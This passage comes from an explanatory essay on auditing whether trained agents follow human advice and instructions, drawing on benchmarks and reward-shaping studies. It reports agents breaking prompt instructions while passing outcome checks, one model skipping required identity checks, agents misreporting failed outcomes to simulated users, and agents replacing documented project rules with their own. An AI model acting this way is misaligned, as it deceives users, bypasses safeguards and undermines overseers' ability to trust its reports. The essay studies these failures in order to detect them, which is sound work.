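Here the methods that rank better when style doesn't help also have higher win rates. The average ranking accuracies, from 54.6% to 58.6%, don't show how much the models still depend on style. When style and the stated preference conflict, even the best method in the table ranks three out of four pairs wrong. An auditor should score those pairs separately, as with pairs where a robot's task and advice conflict.

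Tuning can make a model's ranking of answers worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model with one adjustable parameter chooses among three answers that start out equally likely. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO can put the answers in the wrong order and lower the average reward. When every pair appears equally often, the average reward rises. The parameter can raise one answer's probability only by lowering another's, so the most frequent comparisons can override the rest. Real models have far more adjustable parameters, but the example gives auditors a reason to ask which comparisons the developers collected, as well as how people answered them.

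### Agents that finish the task but break the instructions

When a language model works as an agent, the advice often comes in the prompt, as instructions on how to do the task. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation of 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. In one example, the agent has to email a user's husband to rearrange a family dinner, then text him to check his email. The agent could write a good email and still forget to send the text.

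About half of the tasks have such instructions. Code checks the final state of the services, and language models check the agent's changes, its final message and whether it followed the instructions. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. Yang and colleagues ran twelve models three times on each of 396 tasks, in a simple loop and in each of four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 71,280 scored attempts. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in the OpenHands harness, succeeded 70.0% of the time.

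Of the failed attempts at tasks with instructions, 30.6% passed every check on the final state and the final message but broke an instruction. Scoring only the outcome would have counted them as successes. If attempts at these tasks failed at the benchmark's average rate of about 51%, roughly 16% of all attempts at them would have broken an instruction while passing every other check.

The annotators built these tasks so that a reference model could do the work but would fail once they added the instructions, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. It shows that outcome checks can miss many violations when the instructions are hard. The violations also differ between models. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the rules about when to ask for clarification, while every model broke at least 10.0% of the rules about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls.

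Neglecting some instructions does affect the outcome. In another set of tasks, the prompt told agents to ask the user for anything they couldn't find in the services. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without getting any reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts with a reply. The agents needed the missing information to finish the job, whereas failing to send a text after an email about dinner doesn't change the email.

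Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found a similar gap in simulated customer service, using older models. Their tool, AgentPex, has a language model extract rules from an agent's prompt and check the record of each run against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Most of the violations they counted for this model were trivial, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. More seriously, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times, which neither of the other two models did. Yet all three had similar success rates by outcome score, between 37.5% and 41.4%.

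The 83% figure depends on what counts as a rule. AgentPex also compares runs with a plan that a language model predicts from the task, so some of the deviations it finds may be from steps nobody explicitly required. If instructions are only evidence of what the user wants, an agent that correctly adds two prices without the required calculator may still have done what the user wanted. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers separate binding rules from advisory ones in the prompt.

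### Completed tasks and satisfied users

In MultiVerse, an agent can reach the right outcome and still break an instruction. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also shows the reverse, where following the user lowers the score. The study used 74 web tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model play 44 different users. Each simulated user rephrased the task, sometimes with added conditions, then answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. A separate check scored completion against the *original* task.

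Across nine models and 3,330 runs, completion averaged 0.689 for the original wording and 0.441 for the users' versions. Average satisfaction fell from 4.04 to between 3.10 and 3.59, depending on the group of users.

Of the 646 runs that fully completed a user's version of the task, only 62.7% received the top rating of 5, and 25.9% received 3 or less. For the original wording, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. A lower score can also be a sign that the agent listened, as with a fixed advice weight. One user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending it, so the checker recorded a failure, but the user gave the run 5 out of 5. In 11.2% of the runs that scored below the original wording, the agent stopped as the user had asked.

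User satisfaction is an unreliable substitute for checking, though. Users judged 56% of failed action tasks as done when the agent delivered its result, but only 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Some of the agents that failed had stopped on request, while others had misreported the outcome. Excluding the requested stops, users rated misreported failures higher than honestly reported ones (3.47 versus 3.13).

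A language model playing a person gave the ratings, and Li and colleagues warn that such ratings can't replace feedback from real users. The simulated users also knew the original task, including details they had left out of their requests. The study therefore shows that the two measures can diverge in both directions, but not how often real users would be disappointed.

### Where the parallel with shaped rewards stops

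As with the humanoid, outcome scores in these benchmarks can fail to show that an agent neglected advice, but for a different reason. The advice here is an instruction in a prompt rather than a term in a training reward, and the agent's network doesn't change while it works on the task. Developers may have rewarded following instructions in general, but the model has no learned weight for this particular instruction that an auditor could inspect. The model can also follow the instruction in one prompt and break it in the next.

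The cause is also harder to identify. Under BiPaRS, the weights fell because the advice reduced task reward. An agent that breaks an instruction may be making a similar trade-off, but it may also have misread the instruction, lost track of it or lacked the skill to carry it out. Li and colleagues' results suggest that skill matters a lot. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but still got something wrong. In only 2.1%, the main cause was a stated requirement that the agent never acted on.

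A violation also reveals very little of a preference order. If an agent skips the calculator, the auditor learns only that it took one route instead of another on that occasion, not what it would do with a harder sum or whether it would skip an identity check as readily. Even that single observation is noisy, since outcomes differed 21.7% of the time when Yang and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model, harness and task.

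An auditor could learn more by running the same task many times with and without the instruction, and varying how much extra work the instruction requires. MultiVerse doesn't provide this comparison because its tasks with instructions are different from its tasks without them.

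## Working out what a mismatch means and what to do

A mismatch between the agent's order and the person's can have any of several causes. Training may have overridden the advice because the advice interfered with the task. The task reward may leave out something the person cares about, or the developers may have turned the advice into the wrong numbers. The person may have made too few comparisons or misunderstood them, or the agent may have failed to learn a good reward. Each fault needs a different repair, so it's better to find the cause before retraining the agent.

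### Finding the fault

Suppose a learned controller lands a helicopter less smoothly than a human pilot. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) suggests computing the reward for both landings. If the pilot's landing gets a higher reward, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm failed to find the better one. If it gets the same reward or less, the reward function is at fault. This test works even with an imperfect pilot, as long as the pilot lands better than the controller.

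An auditor can do the same with a robot that stoops. They need an upright run from the same starting state, perhaps from a differently trained agent, to compare with the robot's own run:

1. Compare the shaped returns. If the upright run's is higher, the reward agrees with the person but the policy did not learn it.
2. If the bent run's is higher, compare the runs on the advice reward F alone. If F also favours the bent run, the fault lies in the conversion of the advice or in the comparisons behind it.
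3. If F favours the upright run, add up zF over each run. This shows whether the advice weight was too small to outweigh the task reward or pointed the wrong way.

In the earlier example, the upright run has a task return of 10 and an advice return of 9, while the bent run has 14 and 0. At z = 0.7, the upright run scores higher, 16.3 to 14, so a robot that still stoops needs more or better training. At z = 0.2, the upright run scores lower, 11.8 to 14, because the advice adds too little. At z = −0.2, it scores only 8.2 to 14 because the advice return is subtracted from its total.

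A single pair can be misleading, so Ng repeats the test on every error and counts the results. If 95% of the errors come from the scoring function, better optimisation can remove only about 5% of them. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* adds an earlier check for real machines. If the controller flies well in simulation but not in reality, the simulator is the problem.

F can easily go wrong when it relies on a similarity measure. For states the person never judged, Verma and colleagues suggest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Suppose a state lists torso height, forward lean and speed. A fast upright robot is (1.4, 0, 5), a fast bent robot is (1.1, 0.8, 5), and a slow upright robot is (1.4, 0, 1). The fast upright robot has a similarity of 0.99 to the bent one and only 0.78 to the slow upright one, because speed is its largest number. An F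 that copies the value of the most similar state would treat the fast upright robot as bent. To catch this error, the auditor can compute the alignment coefficient of F alone, on comparisons the developers did not use to build it. Comparing only the numbers that describe posture might be enough to fix the error.

F can also fit the person's choices closely and still be wrong. People may prefer a state because of what it leads to, while the developers interpret that preference as a reward for being there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this mistake can make an agent perform very badly, even in a world with three states. From state 1, the agent has a small chance of reaching state 2 on each attempt. State 2 has a reward of -1 but leads to state 3, which has a large reward and sends the agent back to the start. If people compare the states by their long-term value,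 the fitted reward treats state 2 as good in itself, and an agent that trains on it stays there, receiving -1 at every step. With a 10% chance of reaching state 2 and a reward of 10 in state 3, an agent that kept moving would have averaged 0.75 per step.

An auditor can test for this by showing the person full runs, including one where the agent stays in a state the person liked in the clips. If the person rejects a run that F ranks highly, F does not match what they want. If the coefficient is very uncertain, the auditor should collect more pairs before diagnosing anything.

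When F is sound but the task reward outweighs it, the person may have been wrong about how to do the task, or the task reward may leave out something they want. The numbers look the same in both cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) formalizes the case of an incomplete reward. It splits the true reward into the part the agent trains on and a missing part, and gives conditions under which a policy that is optimal for the training reward is strictly suboptimal for the true one. The bent gait that scores the same as the upright one is a simple example.

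Only the person who gave the advice can settle this. The auditor can show them the best upright run and the best bent run, with their speeds, and ask which they would choose. Someone who thought standing straight would help the robot walk faster will probably drop the advice, but someone who wants the robot to carry a tray won't.

### Training with, without and against the advice

All of these checks examine an agent that has already had the advice, so they can't show what the advice changed. To find out, a developer can train three versions of the agent: one with F, one with no advice, and one with −F. Everything else should stay the same, including the length of training and the runs the auditor uses for scoring.

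This extends what Ng calls *ablative analysis*, which means removing parts of a system to see how much each contributed. In Ng's example, removing a spam filter's special features lowers its accuracy from 99.9% to 94%, and the features that parse the email's text account for 3.9 of those 5.9 points. The reversed version also checks whether the direction of the advice matters. Hu and colleagues used a similar design in cartpole, with helpful advice, no advice and harmful advice, but they compared scores and weights, not implied orders.

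A weight of 1 on reversed advice is the same as a weight of −1 on the original, since R + z(−F) equals R + (−z)F. The table below expresses every weight in terms of the original F, so a positive weight means that training rewards what F rewards.

**The numbers are invented.** Each cell lists three averages over several *seeds* (random starting points for training), in this order: with advice, without advice, and with reversed advice. The five agents perform different tasks.

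| Agent | Task score | Advice weight | Alignment coefficient | Time spent as advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 1.0 / none / −1.0 | 0.8 / −0.2 / −0.8 | 90% / 40% / 5% |
| B | 2,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.1 / none / −0.1 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 90% / 90% / 90% |
| C | 2,000 / 1,950 / 2,000 | −0.6 / none / −0.6 | −0.7 / −0.4 / −0.7 | 5% / 20% / 5% |
| D | 1,950 / 2,000 / 1,950 | 1.0 / none / −1.0 | −0.6 / 0.1 / 0.7 | 10% / 50% / 90% |
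| E | 1,600 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 1.0 / none / −1.0 | 0.8 / −0.2 / −0.8 | 15% / 15% / 5% |

Agent A followed the advice. Its preference order moves towards the person's when it is given the advice and away from it when it is given the reverse, and its behaviour changes in the same way. Following the advice lowered its score by 100 points.

Agent B agrees with the person just as closely, but its order is the same in all three versions, so the advice made no difference to it. The task reward already favoured what the person wanted. An adviser who saw only the coefficient of 0.8 might expect the agent to respond to the next piece of advice too. The auditor should compare the three orders pair by pair, because equal coefficients can come from disagreements on different pairs. It also helps to check the learning curves, because advice can speed up training without changing the result.

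Training reversed the advice given to agent C. The agent ended with the same negative weight whether it started with the advice or its opposite, and both versions scored slightly better than the one without advice.

Agent D is closest to the person's order when it trains on the *reversed* advice, which strongly suggests that the developers encoded F backwards. Agent E's reward matches the person's order, but the agent rarely behaves as advised and scores poorly, so its training probably failed.

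A difference between versions means little if it is no larger than the differences between seeds. Suppose the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.3 from seed to seed. With five seeds per version, two averages have to differ by about 0.38 to exceed twice the standard error. With 20 seeds, as in Hu and colleagues' main cartpole tests, 0.19 is enough. (If the weight is fixed, the coefficient doesn't vary at all, because the developer chose the whole reward in advance. Only the score and the behaviour do.)

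A fourth version with random advice can show whether a gain in score came from the advice's content. Hu and colleagues tried advice rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1. With a fixed set of pushes, their agents reached about 150 steps, compared with 170 for PPO without advice, so meaningless advice hurt performance in that test.

Random rewards can also improve a language model's score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which they raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen much of the test. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model was trained with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. When a mathematics instruction accompanied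 the strings, the model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. So if a language model improves after training on someone's advice, its developer can't assume that the model learned anything from the advice.

### Is it good for an agent to follow advice?

Hu and colleagues treat advice purely as help with the task. By that standard, agent C succeeds, because it got something useful out of bad advice. They also propose, as a general principle for machine learning, that training should try to remove the errors people make when they turn their knowledge into numbers. That makes sense for cartpole, where the adviser would presumably withdraw a bad tip on seeing the pole fall.

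The torque limit in Hu and colleagues' robot experiments comes from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), who wanted to make the robots' motors last longer. Hu and colleagues compared Tessler and colleagues' method with their own, and in Hopper it scored far below the BiPaRS versions that raised the torque. If researchers rank methods by task score alone, a method that keeps to a limit will look worse for doing so.

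Following advice to the letter can also be a mistake. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice. In 100 records of people working with coding agents, 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project.

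Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks with such gaps and tested agents under two prompts. One told the agent to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs. Across eight frontier models, the agents working from evidence met more of the requirements on their first attempt, by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points. They still fell far short. Compared with agents that had the full specification, their rate of complete success was 53 to 67 points lower. (These tasks exaggerate the everyday gap, because the researchers designed them so that the instruction covered at most two of five requirements.)

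This is a good argument for departing from a person's words to serve what they want. It doesn't justify departing from them to raise a task score, which is the only objective of BiPaRS. Even an agent that means to serve the user can overreach. In 25 of the 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the main fault was that the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. Their agents could also find every missing requirement in the project's files or by running experiments, whereas a humanoid can't learn from the physics of walking that someone wants it to carry a tray.

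A low coefficient is a problem if the person would stand by the advice after learning its downsides, but it may be desirable if they wouldn't.

### Changing the task reward or setting a limit

If the problem is in F, the comparisons or the training, the fairly obvious fix is to rebuild F, collect better comparisons or train for longer. The choice is harder when the task reward outweighs advice that the person wants to keep.

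If the person wants an upright robot for its own sake, uprightness arguably belongs in R. The task score will then count it, and BiPaRS can no longer sacrifice it without lowering the score. But someone has to decide how much speed to give up for an upright step, and a weight that works for one robot may not work for another. Tessler and colleagues tried a fixed penalty of 0.1 on torque. With that penalty, a simulated ant stayed well under their 25% torque limit and got a reward of 1,012. A simulated cheetah got a reward near zero, and a humanoid's torque stayed above the limit at 28.5%. Changing R also makes old and new scores impossible to compare.

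A *constraint* avoids setting an exchange rate. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that it can be more convenient to specify constraints alongside a reward than to design all the behaviour through the reward, for example when a robot works near people. Tessler and colleagues' method, RCPO, looks for the policy with the highest task return J_R whose average torque J_C stays within a limit α:

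$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \alpha\big)\right]$$

The agent trains on the task reward minus λ times the torque. The penalty weight λ changes slowly, in proportion to the average torque minus the limit (J_C − α). If the limit is 25%, λ rises when the average torque is 31% and falls when it is 20%, but never below zero. Unlike the BiPaRS weight, λ responds only to the torque, so the agent can't lower it by earning more task reward.

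Tessler and colleagues prove that training ends within the limit, provided that it can't get stuck at a policy that breaks it. The proof doesn't promise the *best* policy within the limit. Their results with a 25% limit show how much the cost varies:

| Robot | Torque without limit | Torque with RCPO | Reward without limit | Reward with RCPO | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 24.3% | 617 | 606 | −2% |
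| Ant | 36.7% | 15.2% | 1,313 | 1,032 | −21% |
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 24.0% | 94 | 73 | −23% |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 26.7% | 2,990 | 1,547 | −48% |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 26.0% | 2,611 | 1,139 | −56% |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 25.2% | 3,364 | 592 | −82% |

Three of the six robots finished slightly over the limit. Walker2d is the oddest result, since it met the limit without any constraint but lost most of its reward with one. The limit itself can't explain that loss, so the training must have gone wrong. The humanoid's tiny loss isn't very reassuring either, because it had little reward to lose. At about 5 points per healthy step, a reward of 617 suggests that it can barely walk and falls after about 120 steps.

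A constraint also needs a measurable quantity and a threshold. "Average torque below 25%" provides both, but a preference for one picture over another provides neither. A limit on average torque still permits short, high bursts, which may be fine for a motor but not for someone standing next to the robot.

### Training for agreement

If the advice consists of comparisons, developers can train a reward to agree with them as closely as possible. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* does this with *Soft-TAC*, a smooth version of the coefficient. A direct attempt to maximise the coefficient would fail because it changes only when a pair switches order, so small adjustments to the reward usually have no effect on it. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a curve:

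$$L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\right]$$

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person prefers run 1 and −1 if they prefer run 2, and α here sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1, the loss is 1 when the two returns are equal. It is 0.24 if the preferred run's return is higher by 1, and 1.76 if it is lower by 1.

Soft-TAC's curve flattens at both ends, so a pair that the reward misranks by 3 has only about 1% of the influence on training that a tied pair has. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting the Bradley–Terry model, it would have nearly twice the influence of a tied pair. Badly misranked pairs therefore have little effect under Soft-TAC, which helps if the person labeled them wrong by accident. But they may also be the few pairs in which the person put safety ahead of speed, so developers should check which pairs the finished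 reward still misranks.

The paper proves two results. First, if the person's choices contain no errors and some available reward fits all of them, a reward minimises the loss exactly when it agrees with every choice. Second, if the person errs on each pair less than half the time, the errors don't change which reward is best. Both results hold only as α grows towards infinity, where the curve turns back into a jump and has no useful gradient to learn from, but the experiments used α = 1.

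| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher | Return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | Return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Soft-TAC and cross-entropy showed no statistically significant differences in Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, and both did much worse than the task's built-in reward. In the racing game, Soft-TAC was clearly faster and left about 1 of 552 laps unfinished, compared with 11 for cross-entropy. However, the researchers labelled the 1,429 preference pairs in that game automatically by lap time, without human input.

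A test of driving style is closer to real advice. Experts ranked videos of races from aggressive to timid, which produced 118 pairs. The reward for timid driving put a weight of 2.4 on avoiding collisions, compared with 0.5 in the default reward and 0.8 with cross-entropy. The resulting agents collided less, left the track less and finished in significantly worse places than agents with the default reward. The timid agents drove as the experts' rankings implied they should, although someone who judged them by race position would call that a failure.

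In that test, Soft-TAC adjusted only the weights on overtaking and collisions. BiPaRS chooses the advice weight z to maximise task reward. Developers could instead tune z as Soft-TAC tuned those weights, to maximise agreement with the person, but this would not filter out bad advice.

High agreement also doesn't ensure that an agent can do the task. Among the reward functions that practitioners tuned by hand for Lunar Lander, one with a coefficient of 0.68 produced no successful landings, while another with 0.62 produced a successful landing every time.

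### Keeping the policy and telling the person

The easiest remedy is to leave the agent as it is and tell the adviser which advice the agent rejected, as Verma and colleagues propose. This requires no further training and suits advice that was only a means to an end.

A useful message would describe the behaviour and how much changing it would lower the score. For example, the robot walks bent to gain speed, and the best upright gait found so far scores 2,000 instead of 2,400. The adviser can then withdraw the advice, ask the developers to retrain the robot, or decide not to use it. If the advice was a safety limit, the robot shouldn't operate near people until the adviser has decided.
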